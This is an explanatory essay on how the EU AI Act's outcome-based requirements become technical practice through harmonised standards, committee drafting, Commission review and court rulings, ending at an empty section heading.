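# How standards bodies, industry groups and compliance vendors turn AI law into technical practice

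## What is an outcome-based rule, and what does it leave undecided?

An outcome-based rule is a legal rule that states the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a rule may limit how much of a hazardous chemical workers breathe, and a factory can meet the limit by installing fans, sealing its machines or changing its ingredients. Much of the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, takes this form. It requires "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" marking of AI-generated content without specifying numbers or tools. Someone has to supply those details before a firm can build a product to the rule or an inspector can check one. Standards committees, industry coalitions, the drafters of voluntary codes, and firms that sell audits and compliance software do this work.

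### Three ways to write a safety rule

Regulators have alternatives to requiring a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule applies while the firm is acting, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule, the paper's name for an outcome-based rule, applies to the results. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, keep records showing that it followed the plan.

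Prescribing the technology makes sense when firms run similar operations and their methods hardly change, because the regulator can find one good solution and apply it to everyone. Where firms differ, the same equipment will waste money at one plant and do too little at another. A prescribed method also weakens the incentive to look for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of pollution control, where firms required to buy a particular control technology may rely on it and never look for a process that uses less of the polluting chemical.

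A rule that prescribes the result avoids this, since each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply and switch when a better one appears. But the government has to be able to observe the result or a good proxy for it. For example, a regulator can estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what the plant burns, without a detector on the chimney. The case for an outcome-based rule is weaker when observing the result or a proxy is too expensive, as it often is.

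American meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm lists the hazards at every stage of processing, finds the points where it can control them, sets and monitors a limit for each point, and writes down what it will do if a limit isn't met. The firm chooses the limits itself and needs no approval in advance, though inspectors may read the plan and records, take samples, and find the firm in violation afterwards.

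Supporters of such rules argue that firms know more than regulators about their own risks and are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves. Outside certifiers can also make a small enforcement budget go further. Critics argue that a firm may write a good plan and skip the expensive parts unless the regulator can tie the plan to the public goal. Under a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for instance, firms had to plan reductions but had no duty to carry the plans out, and the public could not read them.

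Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule on whether the government can measure results cheaply and whether firms are similar and their technology is stable. The first condition favours an outcome-based rule, and the second makes a technology-based rule workable. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when neither condition holds.

Fast-moving technology is therefore a strong reason not to prescribe methods. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and a list of approved techniques from that spring would soon have been out of date. The EU also had an established alternative. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, its lawmakers have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Ombudsman has recounted. The Commission's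 own guide to product rules says these requirements should be precise enough for firms and authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). It is doubtful that the AI Act meets that condition, at least for accuracy.

### The AI Act's categories

The Act's duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A firm that only uses the system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

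The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring and apps that produce fake nude images. Next are high-risk systems, where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in power grids or surgical robots. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved, and everything else is largely free of new obligations. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms build into their products.

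According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU lawmakers pushed back these high-risk dates in a 2026 amendment.

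High-risk AI looks like a difficult case under Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions. An exam scorer and a surgical robot have little in common, and the methods behind both change quickly. Results are also hard to observe. One reason the Commission gives for the Act is that nobody may be able to tell whether a hiring system has treated an applicant unfairly. One would therefore expect management-based rules. The Act has some, including a duty to run a risk management system, but for accuracy the lawmakers specified a result.

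### "Appropriate" accuracy and the choices behind it

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure for an appropriate level, but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

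Accuracy has a looser meaning here than in machine learning, where it is the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read it as how well the system performs the job it was built for. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that job is the "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore decides in advance what accuracy will be measured against.

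An engineer then has to pick a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the problem with software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. One such app was claimed to be 99.8% accurate. Because melanoma is rare, a program can reach that figure without detecting any cases. Suppose 2 people in 1,000 have it. Program A always answers "no melanoma", so it is right about 998 people and scores 99.8%, but it misses both patients. Program B flags 52 people, including both patients, and scores only 95% because of its 50 false alarms.

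Recall, the share of real cases that a program finds, reverses the order, with 0% for A and 100% for B. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and for B it is 2 in 52, or about 4%. A makes 2 errors, both missed melanomas, and B makes 50, all false alarms, so B is the better product only if one missed melanoma is worse than 25 false alarms. The Act does not set a ratio between the two, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that weighing a patient's death against a clinic's efficiency is itself ethically controversial.

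Engineers often fold precision and recall into a single number, the F-score:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where *P* is precision, *R* is recall, and a β above 1 favours recall. Program B scores 0.07 with β = 1 and 0.17 with β = 2. Neither figure would tell a hospital that B found every patient, and an auditor who sees only the score would struggle to recover the judgement that went into β. Reporting the two metrics separately is more open, but the judgement then comes back as two pass marks. The provider must list its metrics in the technical documentation and justify them. Neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe which metric suits which use, or what a good justification looks like.

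The developer must next choose test data that resemble the people on whom the system will be used, because melanoma looks different across populations. The usual technique, stratified sampling, keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the test set as in the full data. It works well for one or two characteristics. To balance sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together, the developer needs either an enormous dataset or a compromise that gets each characteristic right separately but may get combinations wrong, so that poor performance on, say, Black women goes unnoticed. Smaller problems arise because hospitals use different cameras and one patient may contribute several images. Splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the images in other respects.

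Someone also has to set the pass mark, such as whether the system should match the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software has to beat dermatologists if it replaces a yearly check-up by one. A lower pass mark may be enough if the software only adds a check for people who would otherwise rely on their family doctor. A system for a wholly new task has no human comparison. Every test score also has a margin of error, so the pass mark must specify whether the whole margin has to be above it or only the middle.

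Finally, the provider must draw up a signed EU declaration of conformity for each high-risk system and keep it for ten years. Drawing it up makes the provider responsible for compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 47* page. The declaration must give the signatory's name and function, according to SpringLex's *Annex V EU declaration of conformity*, but the firm chooses who signs. It might choose the head of engineering, who knows about the 52 flagged patients, or a compliance officer who has seen only the F-score.

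The duty to mark AI-generated content is similarly open-ended. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that machines can detect the output as artificial, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The lawmakers did not specify how to mark a file or how much cropping or compression a mark should survive. Providers should also take account of cost and of the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards", so what the law requires depends partly on standards that others write.

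### From the law to the product team

Several groups between the legislature and the engineer each have their own decisions to make. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, which adopted the Act, decided which systems it covers and what result each duty requires. For high-risk systems, the Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. The Commission chooses which legal requirements need a standard and by when. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. Commission officials attend CEN and CENELEC's meetings but do not draft the standards.

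JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI, drafts the standards, and its experts join through their national standards bodies. The experts can decide which tests a provider runs, which records it keeps, and which steps the standard requires ("shall") or only recommends ("should"), but they cannot change the law. The Commission reviews the finished text and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission may write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications.

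Researchers disagree about how far the committee can settle a question like the melanoma pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept that a general AI standard cannot contain thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a second layer of standards for particular fields, so that a clinical standard could set a minimum recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that more specialised standards will settle such questions either. They observe that standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and that existing international standards on AI testing cover procedure much more than acceptable performance. The second view seems more likely to hold for the next few years, since a numerical threshold needs a scientific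 consensus that most fields lack. If it is right, a duty that lawmakers wrote as an outcome will reach engineers as a management-based rule that requires them to choose a metric, explain the choice and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer's worry about firms that plan well but follow through badly would then apply.

General-purpose models and the marking of synthetic content instead have codes of practice, which are voluntary documents drawn up under the Act that firms can sign and follow to show compliance. The drafters choose the measures, and the Commission judges whether the code is adequate. A code carries no presumption of conformity, but the Commission warns in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that providers who don't sign the marking code have to prove compliance some other way and may face more requests for information.

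Most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves, without an outside certifier. For certain systems, the law requires a check by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated, and that body can grant or refuse a certificate. Compliance vendors, the firms that sell audits, certificates, advice or software for showing that a rule is met, have no such legal power. They can still influence a company's practices, for instance by choosing which checklist items their software includes, but a provider that buys their help remains responsible for the result.

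The product team has to decide whatever is still open by then. For accuracy, that is most of it: the intended purpose, the metric, the test set and the pass mark. National market surveillance authorities may later disagree with the team's decisions and impose fines. If the provider followed a cited standard, the authority has to prove that the system does not comply; otherwise, the provider has to demonstrate compliance. Nobody yet knows what an authority or a court would accept as "appropriate" accuracy, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

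## How does a private standard gain legal force in the EU?

Private organisations write harmonised standards, and no firm has to follow them. A standard gains legal force on the day the European Commission publishes its reference, essentially a number and a title, in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited there, it would give a provider the safest available answer to what "appropriate" accuracy means. The text stays with the standards organisations, which have traditionally sold it.

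### The New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to remove trade barriers by writing the technical details of products into directives. Every member state had to agree, and talks on one group of products could last for years. In May 1985 the governments settled on the New Approach, in which directives set essential requirements and voluntary standards supplied the technical details. A manufacturer could sell a product that departed from the standards if it proved that the product met the essential requirements.

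Regulation 1025/2012 now sets out how the Commission requests standards from three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI), how it assesses the results and who can object. Each product law then attaches the presumption of conformity to the standards. Article 40 of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems, but only for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

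### From request to citation

The European Commission opens the procedure with a standardisation request. For AI, its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced a May 2023 request that predated the final text of the Act. It requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", and to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. CEN and CENELEC had the right to refuse the request. They had ten weeks from its date, until 31 August 2025, to complete the standards, and they missed the deadline.

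Once JTC 21 has a draft, anyone may comment on it in a public enquiry. The experts then revise the text, and the national standards bodies hold a formal vote on it. Each national body publishes the adopted standard under its own label. The Irish body, for example, published EN 13242, a European standard for the crushed stone and gravel used in building works, as I.S. EN 13242.

At this point the document has no special status under the AI Act. The Commission assesses whether it satisfies the request and the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. Citations used to appear in the journal's section for notices, but after a 2016 court ruling the Commission moved them to the section for legislation. The presumption of conformity starts on the day the citation is published. The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it answered questions that the European Ombudsman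 had sent in September 2025.

A standard may cover only some of a law's requirements and may include clauses unrelated to the law. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex, usually labelled Annex ZA, that pairs its clauses with the legal provisions they support. For example, the annex to an accuracy standard might pair clause 7, on choosing and validating a metric, with Article 15(3), on declaring accuracy metrics. A provider that follows clause 7 would then get the presumption of conformity for Article 15(3) but not for Article 15(5), on cybersecurity.

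The request also requires the annex to list the legal requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot be cited as covering the requirement dealt with there. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

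### Why firms follow a voluntary standard

A cited standard shifts the burden of proof and also saves a provider from designing its own evidence, because the provider can refer to a method the Commission has already reviewed.

A cited standard also limits what national governments can demand. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled against Germany for imposing extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered, as it recalled in a later case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016). The AI Act is also a single-market law, so a provider that follows a cited AI standard can probably expect similar protection from extra national requirements.

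Article 43 of the Act gives providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a more direct benefit from using a standard. They may choose to assess themselves only if they have applied the harmonised standards or, where the Commission has written them, common specifications. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of the standard, a notified body has to examine its quality management system and technical documentation. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body has to assess the restricted part. Providers of hiring or credit software assess themselves whether or not they use a standard.

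A similar condition applies to AI inside some regulated products. Toy makers, for instance, can skip an outside check if they follow the toy standards in full. If the toy contains high-risk AI, they can skip the check only if they also follow AI standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A biometric system provider that departs from a voluntary standard has to pay for an outside examination and wait for the result. If the Commission has not cited a standard or written common specifications by December 2027, when the biometric rules start to apply, every such provider will need that examination, however good its engineering.

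### How the Commission restricted EN 18031

The Commission can cite a standard but withhold the presumption of conformity from parts of it. It did so in January 2025 with EN 18031, a set of three cybersecurity standards that CEN and CENELEC had written at its request. The standards apply to radio equipment, the legal category for devices that use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile network. Part 1 covers internet-connected equipment in general and supports a legal duty not to harm networks. Part 2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including toys, baby monitors and wearables, and part 3 covers equipment that handles virtual money.

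*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* gives the restrictions and the reasons for them. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains what each restriction means for a manufacturer.

| Restricted text | Parts | The Commission's reason | Effect on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | 1, 2 and 3 | They justify measures and give examples but set no specifications | No outside check needed |
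| Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on default passwords | 1, 2 and 3 | They allow a user to go without a password | May self-assess if the device does not offer that option |
| Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control in toys and childcare equipment | 2 | Some of the permitted types of access control may not be compatible with control by a parent or guardian | May self-assess if a parent or guardian controls access |
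| Clause 6.3.2.4, on secure updates | 3 | None of the permitted methods is sufficient alone to protect financial assets | Must use a notified body, whatever the design |

Without the restriction on passwords, a baby monitor that let parents skip the password could have fully met the standard and been legally presumed secure. The committee's experts had accepted that option and the national bodies had adopted the text before a public authority caught the weakness at the last stage.

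The restriction on updates had a larger effect. The standard permits update methods based on digital signatures, secure communication channels, access control or other means. The Commission judged that none of these was enough by itself for equipment that handles money, so it withheld the presumption of conformity from the assessment criteria in that clause. A firm whose product falls under the clause must use a notified body even if the product combines several methods. When the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies could do this work. The legal requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, six months after the citation.

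The Commission's handling of EN 18031 shows that it reads the standards closely and is willing to act on what it finds, but also that its power is limited. It withdrew the legal benefit rather than writing a better clause on updates, which left each manufacturer to work out a sufficient method with a notified body.

### Other checks on the drafters

The Commission will review the AI standards using a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist was designed for the outside consultants the Commission often hires to review standards. For the AI standards, the Commission told the Ombudsman that its own AI Office would do the review, with help from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service.

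Under the checklist, a standard should agree with EU legislation and avoid interpreting the law. It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm. These criteria fit a password clause better than they fit much of the AI Act. A risk management system, for example, is a set of activities inside a firm, and choosing an accuracy metric involves judgement. Reviewers who applied the checklist strictly might have to reject clauses that the law makes necessary.

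The Commission did a trial run of the review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also rejected the use of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because its idea of risk differs from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

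After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a standard falls short of the legal requirements. The Commission, which approved the standard in the first place, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications in place of a standard if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is expected within a reasonable period. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one built to a cited standard. Providers are under more pressure to follow common specifications than standards, because they must justify any alternative as at least equivalent.

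The standards missed their August 2025 deadline, which seems to have met one of the conditions for adopting common specifications. Even so, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt them. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it has proposed extending common specifications to more product laws. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that doing this before the planned reform of Regulation 1025/2012 could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

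### James Elliott: a private standard as part of EU law

The 2016 ruling arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction had built on crushed stone bought from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the centre unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage, and that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, particularly on sulphur content. Irish Asphalt appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how far that court could interpret a harmonised standard and what effect the standard had on a contract.

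In James Elliott (case C-613/14), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", so the Court could interpret it. Its main reason was that authorities have to look at the standard to decide whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. A private organisation wrote the standard, but the Commission started, managed and monitored the work, and the legal effects depended on the Commission publishing the standard's reference. The Court reached this conclusion even though using the standard was voluntary.

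The judges kept the practical effect narrow. They reasoned that the construction products directive aimed to let products circulate freely and did not harmonise the rules for contracts of sale. An Irish court could therefore decide whether the stone was good enough using tests other than those in the standard, carried out at a later date. It also did not have to presume that stone made to the standard was fit for its purpose under Irish sales law.

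An AI provider can't be sure that following a cited standard would protect it from a customer's lawsuit. The reasoning in the Dublin case suggests it would not. A court might reason differently under the AI Act, which has wider aims than the old construction directive, including protecting fundamental rights, but it is hard to see why those aims would favour the seller.

### Public.Resource.Org and free access

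If standards are part of EU law, people have a strong claim to read them. Public.Resource.Org, run by the American activist Carl Malamud, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to EU law.

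The ruling concerned requests for documents and did not settle whether all harmonised standards must be published without a request. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), a legal commentary, argues that the ruling creates a duty to publish and calls copyright in the standards into question. According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission has read the ruling as requiring free public access to all harmonised standards, even those derived from international ones.

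That reading alarmed ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, and in December 2024 they sued the Commission in the EU's General Court. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, to assess whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and to consider the effect on international relations. The dispute matters for AI because the Commission allows JTC 21 to base its work on ISO and IEC standards where these are compatible with the Act.

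An EU directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide emissions from cigarettes and requires manufacturers to measure them by ISO methods, which the Official Journal has never published. A foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that the method does not take enough account of smokers blocking part of the filter. A Dutch court agreed that the method did not fit the directive. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost, according to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation had already seen the authentic text, so it could not insist on a different method merely because the Official Journal had not published the ISO one.

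The directive sets the legal limit on tar, but whether a cigarette complies depends on how the ISO method treats the filter. Free access lets the foundation see that choice and criticise it publicly. To change it, the foundation would have to persuade the ISO committee or lawmakers, or win in court on some other ground.

CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) emphasises that the Court again did not rule on copyright. This is a fair reading, and the judges treated intellectual property as a reason for the EU to pay. Public money could therefore replace some of the income from selling standards while the organisations keep ownership of the texts.

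Access to harmonised standards is still uneven. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, from a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, reports that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN, Germany's standards institute, offered 446 of the harmonised ones, or about 12%, free on its platform. Readers could view them online but needed a paid licence for a download or printed copy. Slovenia, by contrast, has used tax money to make harmonised standards free to the public.

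### Has the EU handed lawmaking to private bodies?

The court cases strengthen an old objection to the New Approach, that if a standard is part of EU law, unelected people are writing law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a version of this argument about the AI standards in the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. The European Commission replied that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It also told the Ombudsman that the standards organisations are responsible for drafting the technical content, and that the Commission may not interfere in the substance as long as the standard follows the right procedure and meets the legal requirements.

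Before drafting begins, the Commission has good control over a standard's scope. It chooses the legal articles, the subjects and the deadlines, and it can insist on the Act's own definitions. It has much less control over the hard choices. On accuracy, for example, its June 2025 request calls for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", which repeats the lawmakers' word "appropriate" and leaves the committee to interpret it.

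This also matters for the legal defence. In James Elliott, the judges stressed that the essential requirements strictly governed the standard, and that the Commission had specified exactly which characteristics of the stone the standard had to cover. That is true of a standard for sulphur in gravel, but it would not be true of one that set how many missed melanomas are acceptable, because nothing in the AI Act or the Commission's request provides a basis for that number.

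The Commission can follow the drafting closely. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and five of them worked in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers have no vote, but they explain the law and warn the experts about drafts that the Commission could not cite. Experts who want their standard cited have good reason to listen, so the observers probably have more influence than their formal role suggests. That influence depends on their spotting a problem.

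The Commission has the most power at the end of the process, as the EN 18031 case shows. It can refuse to cite a standard or cite it with restrictions, and no private body can overrule that decision. But refusal is disruptive when a legal deadline is close. If the Commission rejected an AI standard in late 2027, careful and careless providers alike would lose the presumption of conformity, and some would need a notified body at short notice. The Commission could find it easier to accept a weak standard than to leave firms with none. Restrictions ease this dilemma by letting it cite only the good parts.

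The Commission's reply therefore answers the claim that private bodies can make EU law by themselves, since nothing they write has legal effect under the Act until a public institution approves it. The reply is less convincing on who makes the value judgements inside a standard. A reviewer can strike out a clause that permits an empty password far more easily than one that lets the provider decide the acceptable miss rate, because the law doesn't set a miss rate either.

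Some of this may change with the reform of Regulation 1025/2012, which the Commission planned to propose by the end of September 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, the Commission's head of standards policy, Guillaume Roty, said the reform's aims include faster standards, wider participation and compliance with the access rulings. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and fundamental rights. It also wants a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment team to replace the outside consultants (*ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC). A team that included doctors and lawyers as well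 as engineers would be better placed to notice when a testing clause contains a decision about whose errors count.

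## How were the AI Act's standards written, and why were they late?

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one of the standards it requested from them, EN 18286 on quality management. The Act's duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026. With most of the standards unfinished, EU lawmakers postponed them by sixteen months.

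### Drafting for an unfinished law

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, according to a letter from the Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The early request gave the experts more time, but they had to write requirements for articles that could still change.

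The plans slipped early. The public enquiry on prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), was due on 12 February 2025, according to the *AI Risk Management* entry in the catalogue of iTeh Standards, a standards seller. It opened on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months late.

The Commission held its trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, 21 months after the request. Officials complained about technical detail, scope and how the drafts fitted together, which were fairly basic problems for that stage. The drafts need to fit together because the standards depend on one another. For example, the May 2026 risk management draft requires its users to apply parts of prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, JTC 21 had split that document into three, and part 1 covered only logging, according to a list in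 *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) on Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité. Anyone commenting on the risk management draft that summer had to guess where the transparency and human oversight requirements would end up.

The replacement request of June 2025 gave the committee until 31 August, but by then none of the requested drafts had reached public enquiry. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the problems inside JTC 21.

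### The shortcuts of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened that autumn. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). At a meeting on 14–16 October, they changed the drafting procedure.

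Normally the national standards bodies vote on a draft twice, once at the public enquiry and again in the formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures meant to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. Second, if a draft passed its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would start work on the next version straight after publication and deal with the enquiry comments there.

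Under the second exception, if a hospital's expert spots an error in a draft during the enquiry but the draft passes, the error would stay in the published standard. The Commission's review would then be the only remaining chance to stop it from gaining legal force.

Several committee members protested that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which the members found it hardest to agree. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for applying the measures.

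The protesters were right that commenting on a nearly finished text gives a working group less influence than writing it. The enquiry is a real safeguard only if national bodies are willing to vote against a draft after a deadline has passed, and they proved willing to do so.

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials confirmed that the Commission would itself assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, according to the December issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission had caught the optional passwords in EN 18031 only after adoption. Reviewing standards earlier lengthens drafting but makes such late discoveries less likely.

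### EN 18286, the first to be cited

The working group on quality management unanimously agreed on its text on 14 October 2025, the first day of the boards' meeting. The enquiry opened on 30 October, seven weeks later than planned in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) catalogue entry, and closed on 22 January 2026.

The draft standard prEN 18286 failed its vote, even though the experts who wrote it had agreed on it unanimously. A European standard needs enough national members in favour and also enough votes when each country's vote is weighted by population, and the draft met neither requirement. National bodies and others sent in 1,288 comments, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

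The October shortcut did not apply because the draft had failed its enquiry vote. The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to go through requests to reconsider those answers. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that by May the Commission had reviewed the revised text and the national bodies were holding their formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The process took 349 days from enquiry to citation and finished earlier than expected, as the catalogue had forecast publication in January 2027.

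EN 18286 changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claimed when it announced the publication with the words "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Article 17 is not among the articles covered by Article 40's presumption of conformity, although the Commission has treated it as covered. Either way, following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements on accuracy, data or human oversight. It also does not exempt the supplier of a face recognition system from outside examination, because self-assessment of such systems depends on standards for the system, not for the firm's management.

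### How the delay moved the law

On 19 November 2025, the second day of the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would start once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available. It proposed this delay in the same week that its officials were pressing the experts to hurry.

Under that proposal, the start of public duties would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and delays the date for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It entered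 into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Until then, a firm selling hiring software in the EU was legally due to comply in August, with no cited standard to follow.

According to the preamble, the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The preamble calls for the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support in place in good time. The Commission is also to request further standards for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, and these will build on the AI standards that JTC 21 has not yet finished.

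The postponement also exempts more systems from the new requirements. A provider that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Firms that update their software often will lose this exemption sooner than firms that don't, which gives providers a reason to leave their products unchanged.

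Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, has a different criticism. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. The standards committee did need more time, but the amendment does nothing to make the drafting easier.

### Where the other standards stand

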